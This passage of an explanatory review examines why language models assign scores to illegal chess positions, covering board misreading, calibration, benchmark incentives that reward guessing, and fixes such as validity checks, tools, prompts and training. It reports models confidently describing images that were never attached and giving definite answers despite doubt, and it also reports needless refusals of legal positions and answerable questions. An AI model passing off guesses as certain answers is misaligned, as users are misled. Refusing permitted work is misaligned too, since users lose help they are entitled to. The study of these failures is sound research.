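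A model can identify every piece correctly and still answer wrongly. Many of the captures that only look possible involve a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king from attack, and the model can miss the pin. The error rates therefore mix failures to read the board with failures to work out how the pieces affect each other. Asking for a plain list of the pieces would have separated the two, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

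The false FEN made the strongest models worse even though they also had the correct board, so they evidently took some information from the FEN. Only two pieces had changed places, so most questions kept the same answer, and the models could have relied on the FEN a good deal while making only a few more errors.

Results on the question that asks for a legal move suggest that models are better at reading FENs. Given only a long list of moves, GLM-5 failed to give a legal move in 94.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 90.0%. With the false FEN added, they failed in 38.0% and 46.0%, so even these weaker models could use a FEN to find a legal move more than half the time. The likely reason is that a FEN with two pieces out of place still describes the board almost completely, whereas a model given only the moves has to reconstruct the position.

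How a board is written down also affects the error rate. *HalluWorld* includes gridworlds, small simulated rooms with objects in them, which some questions present as a list of objects and others as a drawing. GPT-4o answered 6.8% of the questions wrongly with lists and 13.6% with drawings. The error rates were 15.4% and 29.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 3.8% and 5.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. The comparison is approximate because not every room appears in both formats. A FEN is more like a compressed drawing than a list, since the reader has to count squares.

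One of these rooms contains rows of near-identical objects with a few deliberate exceptions. It tests whether a model reports the pattern instead of the exception, much as it might report a king that is missing from a chess position. When the room appeared as a drawing, GPT-4o answered 22.5% of the questions wrongly and Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning 10.0%, while o3 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning made no mistakes. Some of the questions ask for counts, so not every error is an overlooked exception.

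### From known openings to random boards

A January 2026 study, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compares familiar positions with unfamiliar ones, which *HalluWorld* doesn't do. It uses three sets of 500 positions. The first contains openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions that are not in the database, reached after ten random moves by each side. For the third, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Models received each position as a FEN and had to name the best move.

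The table shows how often the GPT models' moves were illegal when they gave the move by its start and target squares.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Models from other companies showed the same increase. In ordinary chess notation and at the lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of positions, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's last figure is inflated because 200 of its 500 answers for random boards hit a length limit. Excluding those answers lowers the figure to 54.3%, though the remaining positions may be easier.

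Although the rules are the same on every board, much of the increase comes from how often the side to move is in check, rather than from difficulty reading unfamiliar positions. Random placement left the side to move in check in 54.0% of the random positions, compared with only 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must deal with it at once, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards came from positions in check.

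The effect is clearest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, whose illegal-move rate on random boards was 21.9% in check and 0.9% otherwise. The model evidently read very strange FENs well enough to find a legal move almost every time when it didn't have to notice a check, though this may require reading only one piece and its path correctly. Other models, such as GPT-4o, got worse on random boards even without check, so check explains only part of their increase in illegal moves.

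Individual moves sometimes indicate which mistake a model made. In a position from the Ruy López, one of the most familiar chess openings, GPT-3.5 tried to move Black's queen to c8, where Black's own bishop stood. It seems to have misread the board. On a random board, the same model tried to promote a pawn on b7 while its king was in check. It had located the pawn and applied the rule for promotion, but missed the check or its consequences.

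The study's data are public, so one could sort all the illegal moves this way. A move from a square where the player has no piece suggests that the model misread the board. A move that would be legal if the king were not in check suggests that the model read the moving piece correctly but missed a relation between pieces. Some of the violations in the 2025 test, such as both kings standing in check, also involve relations between pieces, so a model could read every square correctly and still overlook them. It could identify a pawn on the first rank as illegal without considering any other piece.

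The study discusses how tokenization might make unfamiliar boards harder to read. Tokenizers give frequent strings their own tokens, so a well-known FEN may be split into a few familiar tokens and a strange one into many short ones. This would also apply to rotated positions, whose first field is a legal FEN field written backwards. The study used only FEN as input, so it can't show how large the effect is.

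Unfamiliar notation does not necessarily cause mistakes. The study cites an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect a double check on a board that used either the usual piece symbols or letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either notation. However, detecting a double check was a much simpler task than choosing a move on a random board.

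### Asking for the pieces first

The two failures would come apart if a model had to work in stages. It would first list every piece with its square, then say whether the position is legal, and only then give a score. For the position with the pawn on g1, the possible answers have different meanings:

| Pieces listed | Verdict | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn on g1 | Legal | The model read the board correctly and misjudged its legality |
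| Pawn on g1 | Illegal, but with a score | The model did not act on its own verdict |
| Pawn on g2 | Legal | The model misread the board and judged the misread board correctly |
| Pawn on g2 | Illegal | The model misread the board and rejected it for some other reason |

A program can grade the answers by building a board from the model's list of pieces, comparing it with the real board, and running the python-chess validity check on both. For rotated positions, the same procedure would show whether the extra kings are real misreadings. If a model lists two kings correctly and then rejects the position because of a third, it made up the third king as a reason and did not misread the board.

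The whole list of pieces has to be right, which is harder on fuller boards. A model that places each piece correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a full board of 32 pieces right only about 72% of the time, compared with 97% for a board with three pieces. Researchers would therefore have to compare boards with similar numbers of pieces and check whether an error affects the violation or only an unrelated piece.

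Listing the pieces also changes the task. Once the model has written "White pawn g1", it can use that text to reject a position it might have scored under the original prompt. A higher rejection rate would suggest that misreading the board was part of the problem, although the extra text also gives the model more computation before it answers. To find out what went wrong in the original answers, researchers should also request the list in a separate query and compare it with the model's original score.

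None of the three studies ran this sequence on illegal positions. Hu and colleagues asked for a silent check and a score, Liu and colleagues asked about relations between pieces on legal boards, and *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* asked for moves on boards that pass a validity check. Other researchers trained probes on chess and tic-tac-toe models, but these probes reconstruct information from activations, which is different from asking a model to describe the board.

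Hu and colleagues could run a simpler experiment with material they already have, by giving the models the 500 illegal positions in words instead of FEN. Their prompt for positions in words contains the same instructions as the FEN prompt, including the one to reject illegal positions. It lists every piece and its square, so the models would not have to decode a FEN. Misreading would be the main cause of the scores if the models then rejected nearly all of the positions, but not if DeepSeek still gave White a certain win after reading "Pawn g1".

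## Are the evaluations of illegal positions overconfident?

A model is overconfident if its certainty exceeds how often its answers are right. The 2025 chess test can't establish this for illegal positions because it recorded the models' scores but not their certainty in those scores. In an answer that Hu and colleagues print in the revised version, DeepSeek Chat gave the position with a pawn on g1 a score of 10,000 cp and a win probability of 1.0, with no error message. Both numbers describe a game that White is winning and don't estimate whether the position is possible, although the answer seems to be an extreme case of overconfidence.

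The first version often calls the models "confident" without measuring their confidence. It applies the word to both Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored a position with a hanging queen at +8,500 cp, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored a position at 0 cp although Black could force mate. A score of 0 cp is as moderate as a score can be, so the size of the score can't be what makes both models confident.

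### Four meanings of confidence

| Meaning | Example | Recorded in the chess test |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme score | 10,000 cp | Yes |
| Stated win probability | 1.0 for White | Yes |
| Probability of the output tokens | 97% for a number and 3% for "null" | No |
| Stated chance of being right | "I am 70% sure that this position is legal" | No |

The size of a score indicates how large an advantage one side has, not how certain the model is. A model can be sure that a position with only two kings scores 0 cp, while its score of +900 cp for a complicated middlegame may be little more than a guess.

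A win probability forecasts the result of a game. In the prompt, 1.0 means that White wins, so a model could give White a 0.5 chance with high confidence. On legal positions, researchers could test these forecasts by having strong engines play out all the positions rated 0.7 and counting White's wins. They couldn't do this for the g1 position without inventing a rule for how the pawn moves.

Even on legal positions, the stated win probabilities can contradict each other. In an example from the revised version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave White a win probability of 0.15 in a position where Black was about four and a half pawns ahead, and gave White the same probability when the colours were swapped. White's chance in the second position should equal Black's chance in the first, so the two answers imply that each side wins the first position 15% of the time and that 70% of games end in a draw. That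 many draws is hardly believable with such a large advantage, so at least one of the probabilities must be badly wrong.

Token probabilities come closer to what people usually mean by a model's certainty. For an illegal position, the probability that matters is that of the score field starting with a number instead of "null". The manifold account's claim of flat entropy is about such probabilities. The answers in the chess test don't show them, because at temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token whether its probability is 35% or 99%.

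A definite answer can hide a lot of uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Each answer looks certain on its own, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing. The chess test asked about each position only once, so it could not detect this kind of inconsistency.

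Once DeepSeek Chat has written 10,000 in the score field, a win probability of 1.0 and an empty error field are the natural continuation, even if the model was close to writing "null" at the start. The three fields therefore aren't separate signs of certainty.

The answer format had no place for the fourth kind of confidence. The closest thing was the rule that a model should leave the numbers empty if it is uncertain about a legal position. If a model follows this rule, giving a score implies that it is certain enough to answer. But the prompt doesn't define "uncertain", so one model might answer when it is 60% sure and another only at 95%. So the test recorded only that models gave scores without a warning.

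### What a test of calibration needs

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the corresponding events happen. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days that a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

No score for an illegal position is correct, so calibration has to concern a different claim, such as whether the position is legal. Suppose a model looks at 500 legal and 500 illegal positions and states the chance that each is legal:

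| Stated chance that the position is legal | Positions | Legal positions | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| 10% | 400 | 20 | 5% |

This model is overconfident when it rates a position as probably legal, because it assigns a 90% probability and is right 80% of the time. It is slightly underconfident when it rates a position as probably illegal, because its rating implies a 90% chance that the position is illegal and it is right 95% of the time.

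If the legal positions are removed, 500 illegal ones remain, 120 with a stated 90% chance of being legal and 380 with a stated 10% chance. Even 10% now looks too high. On a set of only illegal positions, any model that ever gives a nonzero chance of legality will seem overconfident that positions are legal. Researchers would therefore have to mix the 500 illegal positions in the chess test with legal ones to measure calibration, even with token probabilities.

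Whether a model is overconfident also depends on what proportion of the positions it receives are illegal. According to the revised version, DeepSeek Chat gave scores to 55.8% of the illegal positions and to 97.6% of the legal positions in the colour-swap test. If half of all positions were illegal, about 64% of its scores would be for legal positions. If only one in 100 were illegal, the figure would be 99.4%. A model that treats nearly every FEN as legal might be well calibrated for ordinary users, who mostly send positions from real games, but badly overconfident in a test full of illegal ones. The warning in the prompt should have made the models less likely to treat a position as legal, but it didn't include the proportion of illegal positions.

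A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell legal positions from illegal ones. In the mixed set above, a model that stated a 50% chance of legality for every position would be perfectly calibrated.

We also cannot assume that the six chess models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, GPT-4's probabilities for its answers closely matched how often they were right, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. The six chess models are commercial products that have also had further training, so their token probabilities may be a poor guide to their accuracy.

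### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that classifiers made of rectified linear units (ReLUs) are bound to give high-confidence predictions for inputs unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

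A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the network computes each class score with a linear formula. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor α moves it outward in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the highest score and the others widens without limit.

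The network turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes whose scores differ by a gap *g*, the leading class gets the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

Suppose the gap is 0.5α. The leading class then has a probability of 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, so the network becomes almost certain simply because the input is far away.

The theorem covers almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in their formulas for a region. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number doesn't prevent the effect, because the gap between them still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high for the inputs that produce the effect.

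Some classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the class scores the farther it is from the input. When the input is far from all the examples, every class score is close to zero, so each of *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*. High confidence far from the training data therefore comes from particular network designs rather than from learning in general.

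The theorem doesn't directly apply to a language model that reads a FEN. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A FEN consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed embedding, so it can't be scaled up either. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are also not piecewise linear. They combine tokens using weights that depend on the input, and they usually rescale their activations to a standard size between layers, which keeps the activations from growing as the proof requires.

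Even a version of the theorem for transformers wouldn't explain why a model writes a number, because it would guarantee near-certainty about some answer, and that answer could be "null". It would also fit badly with the manifold account in the first version of the chess paper. That account explains the scores by how close illegal positions are to legal ones, while the ReLU theorem concerns inputs very far from the training data.

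### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues look for the cause in what training and testing reward. One part of their argument covers pretraining, and the other covers how finished models are graded.

The first part compares producing statements with judging them. Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If the model judges poorly in this way, it must also produce errors.

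To make this precise, let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. The judge faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Write err for the probability that the model produces an error, and err_judge for the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. Then

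err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a limited kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often statements from the training distribution do. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements that pass the threshold together.

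A second version of the theorem applies the bound to questions, using the number of valid and wrong answers to each one. For example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the judge gets 20% of the test wrong and δ is zero, the model must give a wrong date for at least 2 × 20% − 2/364, or about 39%, of the questions.

So a model can be calibrated in this sense and still make many errors. A model that judges validity badly but seldom errs must have a large δ. The 764 scores that the six models gave to illegal positions therefore don't by themselves show that the models are miscalibrated.

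The theorem sets no minimum for how often a model scores illegal positions. It is about invalid outputs, whereas in the chess test the input is invalid. This is true even if an illegal FEN counts as a question whose only valid answer is "null", which makes every number an error. The error rate in the theorem is an average over questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. If one training question in a million contained an illegal FEN, a model could answer all of them with a number and add only one in a million to its error rate. Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar questions as a source of errors, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, but they give no theorem for these.

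The second part of the argument concerns the training after pretraining, and it fits the chess test better. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, a guess averages 0.3 points and abstaining gets 0.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns

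0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points,

and abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 3 corresponds to *t* = 0.75. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false statement. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests may teach them to guess.

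Applying this to illegal positions takes an extra step, because "null" is the right answer there rather than an abstention. Suppose a benchmark gives a point for an accurate score on a legal position and a point for "null" on an illegal one. Let *q* be the chance that a position is legal, and *a* the chance that the model's score is accurate if it is. A number then earns *qa* points on average, and "null" earns 1 − *q*. If *a* is 0.5, "null" is the better answer whenever *q* is below two thirds. Right-or-wrong grading would thus encourage a model to reject positions it suspects are illegal.

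Models have an incentive to guess when every position in training is legal, because they are never rewarded for answering "null" but are sometimes rewarded for even a poor score. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe models had this incentive, since only a move could earn them a reward. It is unknown whether the six chess models had it too, because their developers haven't published the relevant training data. The chess models rejected 73% of the illegal positions, so if they had a habit of guessing, they usually didn't follow it.

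The incentive account explains why a model answers when it is uncertain, but models also give some wrong answers without being uncertain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The researchers attribute the error mainly to V3 being a poor model for this task, partly because it receives the word as a few chunks and not as separate letters. Similarly, a model that miscounts the empty squares in `6P1` might put the pawn on the wrong square, but the position would still be illegal because pawns can't be on any square of that rank. To mistake the position for a legal one, the model would also have to lose track of the rank, and then it might have no reason to be uncertain.

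Token probabilities would help separate guesses from errors of this kind. If DeepSeek Chat gave "null" a probability of 40% for the g1 position, its score would look like a guess made despite doubt. A probability of 0.1% would suggest that the model had misread the board or never seriously checked it. If a provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers could estimate them by sending the same query 200 times at temperature 1 and counting the null answers. For a true probability of 40%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

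### Descriptions of missing images

Language models also give confident answers when the input is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and number plates. On average, the models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

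This study, too, counts an answer as confident if it contains no warning. GPT-5 judged the answers and marked every one that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. So, like the chess scores, the rate of confident answers doesn't measure calibration.

Another experiment by Asadi and colleagues did reveal some of the uncertainty behind the answers. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis based on a nonexistent medical image, falsely stating in the prompt that there was one attachment. They did this for five kinds of image, 200 times each, with different random seeds. The diagnoses varied widely for the same kind of image. Some answers were "normal" and some gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. Someone who read only one answer couldn't have known how much the others differed.

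Models also disagreed with each other. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that wasn't there, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The scores for the g1 position varied similarly, from 0 to 10,000 cp.

The models answered a larger share of the image questions than of the illegal positions, 25.5% of which got a score. The prompts may partly explain this difference, because the image questions assumed an image was present, while the chess prompt warned of illegal positions. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess and give a reason, its accuracy on three benchmarks was lower than on the same questions without this notice. They suggest that a model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, but they didn't identify the mechanism. The instructions to guess and give a reason may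 also have contributed to the drop.

Misreading might explain some of the chess scores, but it can't explain the answers about missing images, because there was no image to misread. Closeness to a valid image is an unlikely explanation for the same reason. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training on images together with questions lets models learn to answer from the question alone. In chess, the equivalent would be a model that gives a score because the prompt asks for one, without using the board to check whether the position is legal. The 2,195 rejections show that the six models didn't always work this way, but they may have produced some of the 764 scores like this.

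## What makes a model reject illegal positions more reliably?

The most dependable way to stop a language model from scoring illegal positions is to check each FEN with an ordinary program first. The alternatives let the model decide and try to improve its decisions with tools, instructions, reasoning or training. Each remedy is useful for the illegal positions it catches, but it may also reject legal ones.

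### A check before the model

Take the position with the pawn on g1, with the surplus rank removed:

`1k6/8/8/8/8/8/7K/6P1 w - - 89 156`

A library such as python-chess can process it as follows:

1. Split the line at the spaces, which gives six fields.
2. Split the first field at the slashes, which gives eight ranks. With the surplus rank, the program would stop here.
3. Add up the squares in each rank. `1k6` gives 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, and the other ranks also come to eight.
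4. Place the pieces: Black's king on b8, White's king on h2 and a White pawn on g1.
5. Compare the board with the list of conditions. Each side has one king, neither has too many pieces, and neither king is in check, but there is a pawn on the first rank.

The software then returns an error, and the language model never receives the FEN.

According to the revised version of the paper by Hu and colleagues, python-chess's check rejects all 500 of their illegal positions. It would also have accepted the rotated legal positions, for which the six models gave 1,367 null answers. Python-chess makes no errors on this test partly because Hu and colleagues discarded any pawnless position that it reported as invalid.

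The check misses positions that are illegal only because of their history. In this one, White's bishop has somehow reached a3:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/B7/PPPPPPPP/RN1QKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

The bishop started on c1, and White's unmoved pawns on b2 and d2 block its only ways out. It can't be a promoted pawn, because White still has all eight pawns. The position is illegal, yet it meets every condition on the list. A board where White has eight pawns and two queens but only one rook also meets them all, because the program counts pawns and total pieces but doesn't check where the second queen came from.

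Some positions that Hu and colleagues treat as legal may have the same problem. Their pairs of positions one move apart start from games of Atomic chess, a variant in which a capture also blows up nearby pieces. These positions pass the check, but Hu and colleagues concede in the revised version that they are not necessarily reachable in standard chess.

A correct check never rejects a legal position, because every legal position meets its conditions. It can still frustrate a user who copies a position from a book and leaves the castling rights at `KQkq` although a king has moved. The FEN is illegal, but the pieces are placed legally and the user wants a score. Software could delete the impossible rights, as python-chess did for the rotated positions, but doing so silently might hide a typo in the king's position.

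### Tools that the model can call

A program can also supply facts and leave the decision to the model. *Hallucinations on the Board*, from August 2026, tested this on chess commentary. It gave models a FEN and a move from each of 325 positions and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. Four models did this with and without a set of more than 15 tools, which could name the piece on a square, list legal moves, find attackers, play out a variation or consult Stockfish.

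GPT-5.4 then split the commentary into claims, and each claim into parts that it could check with the same tools. A claim counts as correct only if all its parts are true. One claim was that a queen move to e4 centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. Only the first part was true, so the claim counted as incorrect.

| Model | Wrong parts, no tools | Wrong parts, tools | Correct claims, no tools | Correct claims, tools |
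|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 40.5% | 57.1% |

Every model made fewer errors with tools, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro gained much on whole claims. The researchers sorted the errors into five categories:

- board comprehension, such as a piece on the wrong square;
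- legality, meaning moves that can't be played;
- quality evaluation, such as praise for a blunder;
- tactical reasoning, such as a threat that doesn't exist;
- other errors.

Legality checks and board queries largely eliminated elementary mistakes about pieces and moves. Errors about move quality also became rare, since the models could query the engine. Most of the remaining errors were tactical. Models misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked a defence or invented a forced sequence.

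The true error rates are probably higher. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the claims and agreed with 83–94% of GPT-5.4's "wrong" labels, but only 14–57% of its "correct" labels.

Board queries could help a model detect an illegal position, because it could look up which piece is on g1 without counting squares in a FEN. But none of the listed tools reports whether a position is valid, and the study didn't test illegal positions. A model with these tools could run Stockfish on the g1 position, get a score such as +511 cp, and treat that score as evidence that the position is legal. A tool set for detecting illegal positions needs a validity check, preferably one that runs automatically every time.

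Evidence from another domain supports running it every time. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models questions about the video game Minecraft. The documents the models could search didn't contain the answers to 300 of the questions, because the relevant items were added to the game's wiki later. Giving the models five retrieved passages made them significantly more likely to admit that they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 configurations. When the models could judge whether the passages were sufficient and request more, they became significantly less likely to admit it in 30 of 40. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

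### Instructions to check first

The prompt in the 2025 chess test instructed the models to validate each FEN first, but they still gave scores to a quarter of the illegal positions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of general questions, which include questions with missing details, false premises or unknown answers. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. It didn't significantly lower precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

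Stricter wording can cause more needless refusals. Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt from another benchmark that allowed answers only from the supplied text, and it made models decline many answerable questions.

Even a small rate of false rejections matters if most positions are legal. In the 2025 test, GPT-5.1 rejected 90% of the illegal positions and withheld a score from 2.2% of the legal positions in the colour-swap set. If these rates held for 10,000 FENs, 100 of them illegal, the model would reject 90 illegal positions and leave about 218 of the 9,900 legal ones without a score, so about seven in ten of its null answers would be wrong. A stricter prompt might catch the last ten illegal positions, but if it raised the 2.2% rate to 2.3%, it would also leave about ten more legal ones without a score.

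### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning should help a model that has to count squares, because it can write out the board before it fills in the score field. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model in the 2025 chess test, rejected the most illegal positions, but reasoning isn't the only difference between it and the other five. Hu and colleagues write in the revised version that a proper test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

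In tests on other kinds of questions, reasoning mostly reduces abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Raising the limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

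The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The models it tested identified that information was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept going and abstained less reliably than people did on similar questions. In chess, such a model might notice the pawn on g1 and still score the position.

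These comparisons involve extra training as well as extra reasoning. Thakur and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in 13 models. Without retrieved passages, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them, with an average drop of 14 percentage points, and significantly raised it in none. With passages, the effect varied by model.

When the models no longer abstained, they mostly denied that the item existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B with reasoning replied that the game had no such item. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model couldn't know what had been added later. When they counted denials as abstentions, their finding about reasoning changed. In chess, though, a model should flatly deny that a position with two White kings is legal. If reasoning makes models readier to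 declare things impossible, it could lead them to reject more illegal positions, but also more unusual legal ones.

A statistic that can't be true is a closer parallel to an illegal position. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether impossible statistics reduce a source's influence on a model, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on and off. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid ones, differing by at most 0.03 on the study's scale. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which used medical questions, reasoning made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain.

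A model can still reason in its answer when its reasoning mode is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B in non-reasoning mode still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer on a mathematics test, compared with 11,394 in reasoning mode, and used phrases such as "wait" in the visible text. Comparisons between the two modes may therefore understate the effect of reasoning. The chess prompt would allow a cleaner test because it forbids any text before the JSON object.

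None of these experiments used illegal chess positions. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's answers about visible boards in *HalluWorld*, so it may well help models notice what makes a position illegal. The abstention studies suggest that a model can notice the problem and still not give a null answer.

### Rewarding legal moves

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, used reinforcement learning to make small chess models play more legal moves. They had trained ten models with 50 million parameters each, one on the games of each of ten grandmasters. In the additional training, a model proposed eight moves for a position and received a reward for each:

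- 1 for a legal move;
- 0.5 − *d* for an illegal move in correct notation, where *d* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much its text differs from that of the nearest legal move;
- −1 for malformed notation.

The training method was GRPO, as in the tic-tac-toe study. After training, nine of the ten models played a larger share of their games against Stockfish without an illegal move. The models also drew 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points more of their games, and most won slightly fewer.

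This training gives a model no reason to reject illegal positions. Write *D*(*s*) for how often a position *s* appears in training and *r*(*s*) for the average reward that the model earns there. Training tries to raise

Σ *D*(*s*) · *r*(*s*).

The games all start from the standard position, so *D*(*s*) is zero for every illegal position. Two models that play identically in legal positions therefore receive the same total reward, even if one would reject every illegal position and the other none. A null answer would also count as malformed notation and receive −1. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe models likewise learned to make legal moves without learning to reject impossible boards.

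Learning to move legally might improve skills, such as noticing checks, that a model needs to spot some faults. The model would still have to learn to answer "null" when it spots them.

### Training on invalid inputs

A more direct approach is to train the model on invalid inputs and reward it for declining them. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with questions that lacked necessary information. Some were school mathematics problems with a necessary quantity removed, which is similar to removing a king from a legal chess position. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

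They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their reward combines correctness with a penalty for reasoning on after the gap is clear:

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and abstains after 20 sentences, it earns 0.625. Abstaining after 8 sentences raises this to about 0.81. Guessing an answer after 20 sentences earns 0.125.

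Abstention recall rose by an average of 0.175 according to the paper's results section, but by 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions, which counts any needless abstentions as well as wrong answers against the model, fell by 0.03. A simpler reward for correctness alone also raised recall, while lowering accuracy by 0.02, so much of the benefit may come from the unanswerable questions in the training data. Adding a plain length penalty to that simpler reward lowered accuracy by 0.09.

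It may be possible to make a model reject illegal positions more reliably without retraining it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes an intervention that made reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, while their accuracy on answerable ones stayed about the same.

Neither study involved chess, but the training data would be easy to make. A program could take legal positions from games, break one rule in each and confirm the fault with python-chess. Including both the original and the altered position would stop the model from learning that certain openings or piece counts mean "illegal". The set would also need strange legal positions, such as rotated boards without pawns. If all the legal examples came from ordinary games, a model could get a high reward by rejecting anything unfamiliar, which is close to what Grok 4.1 Fast did with rotated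 boards.
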